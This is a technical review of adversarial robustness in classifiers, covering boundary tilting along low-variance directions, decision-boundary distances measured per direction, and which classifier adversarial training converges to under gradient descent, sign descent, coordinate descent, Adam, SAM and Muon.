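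Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that a linear classifier can rely heavily on a direction in which the data barely vary and lose almost no accuracy. Suppose each example has two coordinates. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.3. The second is pure noise with standard deviation 0.001. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an error rate of 0.043%, and its boundary is at distance 1 from the centre of each class.

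Tilting the weight vector 89 degrees towards the second coordinate makes the weight on that coordinate 57 times the weight on the first. The second coordinate varies so little that it still adds little noise to the score, and the error rate rises only to 0.053%. But the distance from each class centre to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.017. An attack that covers this distance moves the second coordinate by about 17 of its standard deviations, further than it lies from its mean in any ordinary example.

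Tanay and Griffin derive a general formula for the share of normally distributed examples whose label changes when the weights tilt. If the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the weights from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the examples.

The formula shows that tilting the boundary can barely affect accuracy, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other, then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. They trained linear support vector machines on these images and measured the angle between the weights and the line joining the two class means. The angle was about 3 degrees when the classifier could misclassify some training images, and 87 degrees when it had to separate all of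 them. At 87 degrees, the adversarial perturbations were barely perceptible. The classifier had separated the pure-noise images using directions unrelated to the classes.

The same happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization, the angle rose from about 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest in between, and with weaker regularization the weights moved into directions of low variance. They never moved into directions in which the data do not vary at all, because those directions cannot help separate the training examples. A support vector machine has no random starting weights that could stay frozen, but it can still overfit.

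A penalty on the weights prevents tilting only if the classifier works directly on pixels. Tanay and Griffin whitened the data, a common preprocessing step that rescales every principal direction to have the same variance. If a direction's original variance was tiny, a small weight in the new coordinates can correspond to a huge weight on the pixels. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could reverse its score.

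They suggested that deep networks are fragile for a similar reason. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### When the extra dimensions carry some information

Haldar, Xing and Song studied a case in which the fragility remains at the end of training. Their data form clusters with d intrinsic dimensions inside a larger input space, and g is now the number of additional dimensions. Each cluster has its own small random offset, which extends into the additional dimensions. These offsets help identify the cluster, so a two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point uses them. Its weights outside the main subspace are therefore learned rather than left over from initialization.

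The theorem bounds the smallest perturbation needed in these additional directions. If the total length of the offsets stays fixed as the input dimension grows, the ℓ2 bound levels off, while the sup-norm bound goes to zero. Part of this difference comes from the norms themselves. The theorem's conditions resemble those of Frei and colleagues and require far more intrinsic dimensions than the 9 to 38 that Haldar and colleagues estimate for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

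In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly. We would expect this if the vulnerable weights carry information about the clusters, because training would then restore them.

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST images and found that wider borders made convolutional networks easier to attack. Their theorem does not directly explain this result, because a constant border contains no information about the digit. In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18s to distinguish photographs of dogs and churches at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The number of input dimensions rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed. Networks trained at higher resolutions were less robust to sup-norm attacks.

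Higher resolution does not have this effect on every classifier. Tanay and Griffin enlarged their images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 at 28 pixels and 31 at 200 pixels. The average change per pixel was about the same, so the extra dimensions did not make the classifier more fragile.

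### Useful directions that training learns slowly

A boundary can also be too close to the data because it relies too little on a low-variance direction. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and usually distinguishes the two groups, but a hummingbird's wings are shorter than those of some insects. The presence of a beak varies much less but separates the groups completely.

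Suppose the wide coordinate is spread evenly from −10 to 30 for positive examples and from −30 to 10 for negative ones, and the narrow coordinate equals the label. The best boundary uses only the narrow coordinate and lies at distance 1 from every example. If gradient descent starts with zero weights, its first step gives the wide coordinate ten times as much weight as the narrow one, and about a quarter of the examples are misclassified. Later steps gradually reduce this ratio. When the wide coordinate has 0.05 times the weight of the narrow one, every example is classified correctly, but the nearest examples are still only 0.5 from the boundary.

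The correction is slow because the step size must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, and the curvature in each direction grows with the variance of the data. A direction with a hundredth of the standard deviation of the widest one has roughly a ten-thousandth of the curvature, so learning it takes about 10,000 times as many steps. A frozen weight is the limiting case, where the variance is zero and the correction never happens.

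Haldar and colleagues prove versions of this result for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In an experiment with a non-linear network, training and test accuracy both reached 100% by epoch 100, but the boundary kept moving away from the data long after that. They report that longer training greatly improved robustness, except in networks with batch normalization, which rescales the responses inside a network during training.

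### Measuring the distance in each direction

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found that networks were largely robust in directions that do not help to classify the data, although the preceding arguments suggest they should be fragile there. They used DeepFool, an algorithm that approximates the smallest perturbation needed to change a prediction, and restricted its search to a chosen set of directions. They repeated the search with different sets to estimate the distance to the decision boundary in each.

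Their first dataset had 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the classes, and the other 99 contained normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons and, for comparison, a logistic regression. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance to the boundary:

| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
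|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions of any kind | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The network was five times as robust in the noise directions as in the useful one. The median perturbation, 12.4, was longer than a typical input, which has a length of roughly 10. But the network was not completely invariant to the noise. For one example in twenty the perturbation was shorter than 4.9, and by this measure the logistic regression was about three times as robust to the noise.

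Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that even a linear classifier whose weights start at zero ends up with some weight on the noise, because the noise never averages out completely in a finite sample. After one gradient step on n examples, the ratio of the noise weights to the useful weight is proportional to 1/√n, so with four times as many examples, the boundary is twice as far away in the noise directions.

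Nobody knows the useful directions for images in advance, so they searched for the decision boundary in separate frequency bands. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far at high ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the pattern largely reversed. The features in the data therefore determined where the boundary was close.

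They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network, became almost invariant to those frequencies when trained on the filtered images, but still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% after ordinary training. Further training on filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, which lost the decision boundaries it had at high frequencies.

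### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement over synthetic data comes from the word "uninformative". The noise directions studied by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues carry no information about the class, but the inputs vary along them by as much as 1 unit, which lets training correct the weights. Suppose a classifier has a positive weight on a noise coordinate. Positive examples with negative noise then have low scores, so they influence the gradient more and push the weight down. Negative examples with positive noise also push it down. When the inputs do not vary in a direction, nothing pushes the weight back towards zero.

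This cannot explain the result for the filtered CIFAR-10 images, which have zero variance at high frequencies. Weight decay is probably part of the explanation. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch had a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 (which makes steps in a constant direction about ten times as effective) and a step size that peaked at 0.21. Over 50 epochs, these settings would shrink a weight that received no gradient from the data by a factor of more than 20,000.

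The architecture probably matters too. A fully connected neuron takes the whole image as input, so its weights can keep their initial values in any direction where the images have no component. A convolutional filter's gradient is instead a combination of small image patches. Even in smooth images, these patches vary in every direction that a filter three pixels wide can detect, so none of its weights stay fixed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found similar patterns in several convolutional architectures, but this does not rule out an effect that all of them share.

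Another of their experiments suggests that weight decay is not the only cause. They trained a DenseNet on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10, then continued for 30 epochs with only the low-frequency images. Accuracy on the high-frequency images fell from 57% to 10%, which is chance, and the decision boundaries at high frequencies disappeared. If the weight decay, momentum and batch size were the same as before, a weight changed only by weight decay would have kept about a quarter of its size.

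Training time cannot explain the whole difference, because longer training does not change Melamed and colleagues' frozen weights and only reduces their relative importance. The size of the starting weights has not been shown to explain it either, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not vary it. Changing the starting weights, weight decay and architecture one at a time on the filtered images would separate these explanations.

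Invariance to noise also does not make a network robust if a weak feature does separate the classes. In another dataset from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the classes alternate along one direction at intervals of 10, so a boundary between them can stay 5 away from every example. A second direction separates the classes linearly, but with a much smaller feature. When the size of this feature was below 0.2, the network ignored it and used the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the linear feature. With a feature size of 1, the boundary was at most 1 away from each example, although a boundary 5 away was still available. This is the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues described, here favouring a direction in which the data vary little.

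### Recent measurements

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many fragile directions there are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and in a normally trained ResNet even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. The training method, standard or adversarial, affected the distances much more than the architecture did.

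Fifty directions make up less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so this result is compatible with near-invariance in most of the other directions. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the data vary little in the fragile directions.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also finds that attacks are concentrated in a limited subspace, which it calculates from the trained network at each input. Removing that subspace from the perturbations reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it only to 25.4%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) instead emphasizes the total number of input dimensions, and reports evidence that this number affects both ordinary attacks and attacks aimed at a particular wrong class.

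Low-variance directions cannot explain all adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work by Stutz and others, who found adversarial examples that stay within the set of realistic images. Removing a network's response to everything outside that set would not stop those attacks.

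## Which classifier adversarial training converges to

At every step, adversarial training replaces each example with its worst perturbation within a fixed radius, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed data. Many classifiers can usually bring this new loss to zero too, so the training method still selects one of them. For linear classifiers, we can calculate which one it selects, and the answer depends on both the norm of the attack and the norm of the optimizer.

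### The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

As in the derivation of the robust radius, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the correct-class score of every example by ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖*)).

Training a linear classifier adversarially requires no search for adversarial examples, because every example simply loses the same amount of score.

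With the exponential loss, this reduction becomes a common factor. The worst-case loss equals e^(ε‖w‖*) times the ordinary loss L(w), and its logarithm is log L(w) + ε‖w‖*, so adversarial training adds a dual-norm penalty to the logarithm of the loss. Doubling w doubles this penalty but also doubles every score, and if ε is small enough, log L(w) falls by more than the penalty rises. The weights therefore keep growing, whereas adding the penalty to the loss itself would stop their growth.

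Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identify the threshold as the largest robust radius, measured in the attack's norm, that any linear classifier achieves on the training points. For smaller perturbations, the worst-case loss can approach zero, but only as the weights grow without limit. For larger ones, no linear classifier fits all the perturbed data, and the loss has a single finite minimum, which ordinary training with an explicit penalty on ‖w‖* would also reach.

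### Where gradient descent ends up

Suppose we replace each training point with the whole set of its allowed perturbations. Li and colleagues proved that below the threshold, gradient descent starting from zero converges in direction to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier of this enlarged dataset. This classifier solves

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖* for every training example i.

The constraint guarantees a robust radius of at least ε at every training point. As ε approaches the threshold, the solution approaches the most robust linear classifier. At smaller ε, the solution is a compromise between robustness and a small ℓ2 norm, because gradient descent is still biased toward small ℓ2 norms.

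*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice) gives an example with two positive training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). Adding their mirror images as negative points would not change the solution. Ordinary training converges to the direction of the first point, the one nearer the origin. With a sup-norm training radius of 1/4, the worst perturbation subtracts 1/4 from each coordinate when the weights are positive. This moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so adversarial training converges to the direction of the nearer one, (1, 0).

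| Training radius | Direction of the weights | Sup-norm radius | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.417 | 0.559 |
| 1/8 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.438 | 0.553 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No linear classifier has a sup-norm radius above 0.5 on these points. Adversarial training finds the most robust classifier with perturbations of 1/4, half that limit. The ordinary classifier already withstands perturbations of this size, so the attack would never have changed its predictions. The attack still affects training because it lowers the scores, and it lowers them more when the sum of the absolute weights is large.

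Convergence is again very slow. In this example the first weight grows like 4 log t and the second like 4 log log t, so the ratio of the second to the first falls slowly. With the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the sup-norm radius is about 0.46 at time 1,000,000 and doesn't reach 0.49 until about time 10⁵⁰. Feng and Paudice prove that for sup-norm attacks the error in the direction always shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiple of log log t / log t, and that in this example it shrinks no faster than this rate. The earlier proof by Li and colleagues gave a slower rate and required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, whereas Feng and Paudice's proof allows any constant step size.

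For ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training does not change which classifier gradient descent converges to. The attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from every score, which lowers every classifier's ℓ2 margin by ε and leaves their ranking unchanged. But adversarial training can make gradient descent converge much faster. The part of w that points away from the max-margin direction stays bounded, so the direction improves as w gets longer. If γ is the largest ℓ2 margin, the length of w after t steps grows roughly like (log t)/γ in ordinary training and (log t)/(γ − ε) in adversarial training. At ε = 0.95γ, adversarial training makes the weights about 20 times as long after the same number of steps.

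Li and colleagues show that if ε is set closer to γ for longer runs, the error after T steps falls like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of 1/log T. Choosing ε this way requires knowing γ in advance. They confirmed the speed-up on four points in the plane with ε = 0.95γ. Adversarial training also reduced the ordinary training loss faster in networks with one hidden layer trained to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, although the advantage was smaller in wider networks.

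### Other optimizers and a mixture of norms

Tsilivis and colleagues extended the result from gradient descent to all steepest descent algorithms. They assume the exponential loss, infinitely small steps, and data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. From any starting point, training then maximizes the lowest worst-case score across the training examples, divided by the size of the weights in the norm that defines the algorithm.

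The proof follows the earlier argument for steepest descent in ordinary training. Let γ̃ be the largest worst-case margin, and let v be a classifier of norm 1 that achieves it. The negative gradient is now a weighted sum of examples perturbed to increase the loss of the current classifier w. Since v gives every allowed perturbation a score of at least γ̃, including these, its inner product with the negative gradient is at least γ̃ times the loss. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

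An equivalent problem shows how the attack and the algorithm interact:

minimise (algorithm's norm of w) + λ × (attack's dual norm of w), subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1.

Li and colleagues had noticed this for gradient descent. The factor λ grows with the training radius, so the attack's dual norm gradually becomes dominant. At the largest radius that still allows separation, every algorithm in the family has the same set of optimal classifiers.

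We can see the takeover in the earlier example with one coordinate of size 1 and 10,000 coordinates of size 0.02. The table gives the sup-norm radius of the limit classifier for different sup-norm training radii:

| Training radius | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.010 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.019 | 0.108 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

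The results change when the training radius reaches 0.02, the size of the small coordinates. Above that radius, an attacker can reverse all the small coordinates, so any weight on them lowers the worst-case score. Below it, gradient descent gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its size minus the training radius, so the weights on the small coordinates shrink gradually to zero as the radius grows. Sign descent keeps all the weights equal until the radius passes 0.02, then drops the small coordinates all at once. Coordinate descent finds the most robust classifier at every training radius, as it does in ordinary training.

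Here a training radius of 0.021 produces a robust radius of 1, almost 50 times as large. This is possible because all the fragile coordinates have the same small size. In general, the theorem guarantees only that the robust radius at the training points is at least the training radius.

### Large steps, rising losses and sharpness

Data with one large coordinate and very many small ones can also make adversarial training extremely slow. When a coordinate is smaller than the training radius, training pushes its weight toward zero, but with finite steps the weight keeps jumping across zero. Each of these weights may be tiny, but together they can add a lot to the sum of absolute weights and so to the worst-case loss.

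Feng and Paudice use this to construct a dataset for any training radius below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T. On that dataset, the worst-case loss after T steps stays above a positive constant whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss goes to zero but rises infinitely many times. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large, well-chosen step size can bring it down to about 1/T² after T steps.

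The construction is a worst case. With a training radius of 1, the smallest T it covers is 65, which already requires a dataset with more than 285 million dimensions. The guaranteed loss is about 0.005, compared with 0.69 at the start. For any fixed dataset, the worst-case loss still falls like 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The result rules out a speed guarantee that holds for all datasets, but it does not show that adversarial training is slow on ordinary ones.

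For neural networks, Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any parameter direction. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability. In adversarial training it also rose at first, but then trended downward as it fluctuated. They saw this in a fully connected network, two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. It occurred with both sup-norm and ℓ2 attacks, and with one-step and multi-step attacks. Randomly perturbing the same training data did not produce the downward trend, so changing the inputs at every step is not enough to cause it.

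They also analysed a model with two parameters, x and y, and the loss (xy)²/2, which becomes linear when |xy| exceeds 1. Ordinary training with step size η, from a suitable starting point, ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. If an attacker can shift x by up to c, the final sharpness is at most of order η + c², which is far lower when η and c are small.

The image experiments used sup-norm radii of 2/255 to 4/255, below the usual 8/255. More importantly, sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, not how far an image is from the decision boundary, so these measurements cannot be used to identify which classifier adversarial training converges to.

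### Robustness on new inputs depends on sparsity

If the algorithm's norm does not suit the attack, a linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training point and still fail on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues call this the price of implicit bias. Their upper bounds on the error under sup-norm attack, described earlier, favour a small ℓ1 norm when the true rule depends on few coordinates and the inputs have many nonzero ones, and a small ℓ2 norm in the opposite case.

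The same formulas cover the remaining two cases. Both examples have 512 coordinates, with every nonzero entry equal to 1, and the bounds again omit the division by 2√m. If the rule and the inputs each have only four nonzero coordinates, the ℓ1 bound is about 15 + 4ε and the ℓ2 bound is about 4 + 45ε, so the ℓ2 norm is better until the attack strength ε reaches about 0.26, and the ℓ1 norm is better above that. If all 512 coordinates are nonzero in both, the bounds are about 1,900 + 512ε and 512 + 512ε, so the ℓ2 norm looks better at every strength.

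Simulations contradicted the prediction for the dense case. Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers in 512 dimensions with gradient descent and coordinate descent, and compared how much accuracy dropped from training data to test data. The drops were similar without attacks, but with adversarial training and evaluation under attack, the drop was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent when training examples were few.

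Coordinate descent's average advantage over gradient descent grew as the training radius rose from zero to a quarter of the maximum. At larger radii the methods became more alike, as the theorem predicts. On the dense data, with a training radius of half the maximum, coordinate descent generalized better under attack, but gradient descent generalized better to unperturbed test examples.

### Diagonal linear networks

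A diagonal linear network computes

f(x) = Σ (aⱼ² − bⱼ²) xⱼ,

where the parameters are the aⱼ and bⱼ. Like the network Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ discussed earlier, it can represent every linear function, and its margin problem favours a small ℓ1 norm of the effective weights, here wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ². Tsilivis and colleagues show that the same holds under the worst-case constraints. Under sup-norm attack, the solution is the most robust linear classifier.

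In their simulations, gradient descent on diagonal networks behaved like coordinate descent. When the true rule was sparse and the inputs were dense, both methods did better than ordinary gradient descent even without attacks, and their advantage grew with adversarial training.

But the theorem for diagonal networks guarantees convergence only to a KKT point. In the 10,001-coordinate example with a training radius below 0.02, one KKT point gives the first coordinate zero weight and spreads the weight evenly over the others. The classifier at that point has a sup-norm radius of 0.02, while the optimal classifier has a radius of 1. A coordinate whose parameters are exactly zero receives no gradient, however useful it is. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that convergence to the global optimum can be proved, but they do not prove it.

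### Homogeneous networks

The result for diagonal networks comes from a more general theorem by Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. As Tsilivis and colleagues restate it, the theorem concerns gradient flow on the worst-case exponential loss of a homogeneous network, whose output must not change infinitely fast as the parameters change. It makes two further assumptions:

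- Multiplying all the parameters by a positive number does not change the perturbation chosen for each example.
- The worst-case loss goes to zero.

The parameters then converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ + δ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i and every allowed perturbation δ.

The assumption about scaling is mild. Scaling the parameters of a homogeneous network multiplies its output by the same factor at every input, so the worst perturbation does not change. An approximate attack may not have this property if its step size depends on the size of the gradient.

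The assumption that the worst-case loss goes to zero is much stronger. It implies that the network eventually withstands every allowed perturbation of every training point, which is already the robustness we wanted on the training data. The theorem describes the robust network that training approaches when it succeeds, but does not show that training will succeed. In the slab experiments by Shah and colleagues, adversarial training failed at a perturbation radius that a classifier using all the features could have withstood.

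The earlier example with 100 perpendicular points shows why the training radius matters. The ℓ2 radii were 10 for the network that sums all the points, 14 for the network with one neuron per point and no biases, and 50 for the same network with biases. Only the network with biases can satisfy the constraints at a training radius of 30, but all three can at a radius of 5, after rescaling. Their values of ½‖θ‖² are then about 0.4 for the sum of the points, 1.6 without biases, and 111 with biases.

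When the training radius is small, the fragile sum still does much better on the margin problem than the other two networks. Adversarial training may therefore leave feature averaging in place unless the radius is large enough to rule out the averaged solution or make it do poorly on this problem. This fits the earlier experiment on synthetic clusters, where adversarial training separated the features best at about the largest radius that any classifier could withstand. But the comparison covers only three networks, and a KKT point may be a different network.

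The extensions mentioned earlier, to other steepest descent methods (*Flavors of Margin*) and to nearly homogeneous networks (Cai and colleagues), cover only ordinary training. Wang and others (2025) derived faster convergence for several other optimizers in adversarial training of linear classifiers, but Feng and Paudice note that the Wang analysis does not cover sup-norm attacks.

### Gradient descent and sign descent in neural networks

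For non-linear networks we have no simple formula for the worst-case output, so we cannot tell in advance which optimizer suits an attack. Tsilivis and colleagues tested the question by training the same networks with gradient descent and sign descent. (Coordinate descent changes only one weight per step, which makes it impractical for large networks.)

They first trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases to distinguish 2s from 7s, using small random subsets of MNIST. Without adversarial training, the optimizer made little difference to test accuracy. With adversarial training at a sup-norm radius of 0.2, both optimizers reached 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but sign descent averaged 4.11 percentage points higher on the test images.

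This differs from the linear table above, where sign descent was never more robust than gradient descent. The table concerns the norm of the weights that multiply the pixels directly, whereas in a network with a hidden layer, the optimizer's norm applies to the parameters. The table also reports the radius at the training points, where both networks already withstood the attack.

The ranking was reversed for convolutional networks trained on subsets of MNIST with all ten digits, where gradient descent had higher test accuracy under attack than sign descent. The gap was largest with few training images and a large training radius. These networks had bias terms in their later layers, so they were not homogeneous and the theorem by Lyu and Zhu does not apply to them.

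Both comparisons averaged results over only three random seeds. The convolutional networks were also trained with different learning rates, 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent, and sign descent became unstable at larger values. The experiments show that the choice of optimizer can matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, but they do not establish that either optimizer is generally better.

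The gradient descent runs on the 2s and 7s also showed robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on test images late in training while it keeps improving on training images. This did not occur with sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the optimizer's implicit bias may take effect late in training and either cause or prevent the decline. If so, the limit described by the theorems could be less robust on new inputs than a network from earlier in the same run.

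### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied how two-layer ReLU networks train on inputs that each combine a few features from a large set of perpendicular ones, plus noise. They show that ordinary training gives the hidden neurons useful features but also adds small amounts of very many others, which they call dense mixtures. Adversarial training purifies the neurons by removing these mixtures.

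A dense mixture of features in a neuron's weights can have little effect on how the neuron responds to ordinary inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular features of length 1, and each input contains ten of them with strengths of +1 or −1. A neuron's weights consist of one main feature plus 0.05 times each of the others. When an input contains the main feature with strength +1, that feature adds 1 to the neuron's input. The other nine typically add or subtract only about 0.15 in total, because their signs partly cancel.

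An attacker can change all 10,000 features at once. The neuron's weight vector has length 5.1, so a perturbation of length 0.2 along it can cancel the main feature's contribution while changing each of the other features by only about 0.002. If the neuron used only the main feature, the perturbation would need a length of 1.

Unlike in feature averaging, the neuron has clearly learned one feature, and the fragility comes from small weights that ordinary training barely penalizes. Adversarial training does penalize them, because they have a large effect on the loss under attack.

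Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, on this kind of data, ordinary training produces an accurate network that small perturbations can fool. Adversarial training makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size, even if it generates its examples with a simple one-step attack. Experiments on CIFAR-10 illustrate a similar purification in deeper networks, but the proof covers only the two-layer case.

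They also prove that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust to these perturbations on the same data, whatever the training algorithm. Neither can the network's neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which the hidden features stay fixed. Robustness on this data requires a sufficiently complex model, as in Nakkiran's examples, but ordinary training does not produce the robust solution even when the model can represent it.

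## Changing the optimizer: Adam, sharpness-aware training and Muon

For a linear classifier, replacing gradient descent with coordinate descent can make the sup-norm radius 40 times as large. Coordinate descent is impractical for deep networks, so the realistic choices are stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and alternatives such as Adam, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and Muon. In experiments, the choice of optimizer affects the robustness of deep networks, but usually much less than adversarial training does, and not in the way linear theory predicts.

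### How each method takes a step

SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. A weight with a gradient of 1 moves 1,000 times as far as one with a gradient of 0.001.

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then changes the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where η is the step size and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradients are steady, m/√v is close to +1 or −1, so the two weights above move about equally far. Without the averaging and with ε = 0, Adam is sign descent, which is steepest descent in the sup-norm. RMSProp is similar but does not average the gradient itself, and AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately.

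Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its update. Muon first combines recent gradients into a matrix B and factors it as USVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular and have length 1, and S contains the singular values, which measure how much B stretches vectors in different directions. Muon then sets every nonzero singular value to 1, which gives UVᵀ, and subtracts ηUVᵀ from the weights, where η is the learning rate. If B has singular values 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much in the first direction as in the second, while Muon changes them equally in both. Muon's update is steepest descent in the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. Wang and colleagues found that language models trained with Muon had weight matrices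 with more even singular values than those trained with Adam.

A linear classifier with one output has a weight matrix with a single row, and therefore only one singular value. For this classifier, Muon takes gradient descent steps of fixed length. The direction of its steps can differ from gradient descent only when the weight matrix has more than one row and more than one column.

SAM changes the objective instead of the norm. It minimises the largest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. SAM resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the inputs.

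### Margin maximisation in any norm

*Flavors of Margin* extends the theorem for homogeneous networks from gradient flow to steepest descent in any norm, still assuming infinitely small steps. The margin is now the lowest score divided by ‖θ‖^q, where q is the network's order of homogeneity and ‖θ‖ is the parameters' size in the norm that defines the algorithm.

The proof that a smoothed version of this margin never falls is short. Let L be the exponential loss and let S = log(1/L), which is never larger than the lowest score. Once L is below 1, every training example has the right label, and three facts hold:

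- S grows at the rate ‖∇L‖*²/L.
- ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most ‖∇L‖*.
- Because the network is homogeneous, ‖θ‖ × ‖∇L‖* is at least qLS.

Together, these imply that whenever ‖θ‖ grows by a small percentage, S grows by at least q times that percentage, so the ratio S/‖θ‖^q cannot fall.

*Flavors of Margin* also extends Lyu and Li's result about KKT points to the margin problem in the algorithm's own norm. The extension covers sign descent and coordinate descent, for which an earlier version of the paper had only a weaker result. It also covers a simplified form of Shampoo, an optimizer that, like Muon, uses the spectral norm of each layer.

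In experiments with data labelled by a small ReLU network, each method increased its own margin, but a larger margin did not explain better test accuracy. Coordinate descent often generalised well when used from the start. Switching to it after gradient descent had fitted the data helped only slightly, so most of its advantage seems to come from early training, which the theorem does not cover.

### When Adam and Muon become gradient descent

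Late in training, when the gradients are much smaller than Adam's constant ε, the denominator √v + ε is almost constant, so Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient. *Flavors of Margin* shows this change in two-layer networks trained to distinguish two MNIST digits. Adam first increased the margin that sign descent maximises, then slowly began to increase the ℓ2 margin instead. The second phase appeared only after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷, so a typical run would stop before reaching it.

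Muon has a similar constant, with a similar effect. Computing singular values exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical versions divide the gradient matrix by its Frobenius norm (the ℓ2 norm of its entries) plus a constant ε of 10⁻⁷, then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version converges in direction to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier on separable data, as gradient descent does. With exact singular values, Muon would maximise the spectral margin instead.

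The polynomial is 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵, where s is a singular value. For very small s only the first term matters, so five applications multiply s by about 485. When the gradient is well below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, it is far smaller than ε and the whole update is approximately 485G/ε, which is a gradient descent step.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single example, a 2 by 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ℓ2 max-margin weights are proportional to this matrix, while the spectral max-margin weights are proportional to the identity matrix. The dual-norm formula gives the ℓ2 solution an ℓ2 radius of 2.24 and a sup-norm radius of 1.67, compared with 2.12 and 1.5 for the spectral solution. Losing the spectral bias makes the classifier slightly more robust to both attacks here. The spectral solution is more robust to some other attacks. For example,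 its radius is 3 instead of 2.5 when the size of a perturbation is the sum of its singular values.

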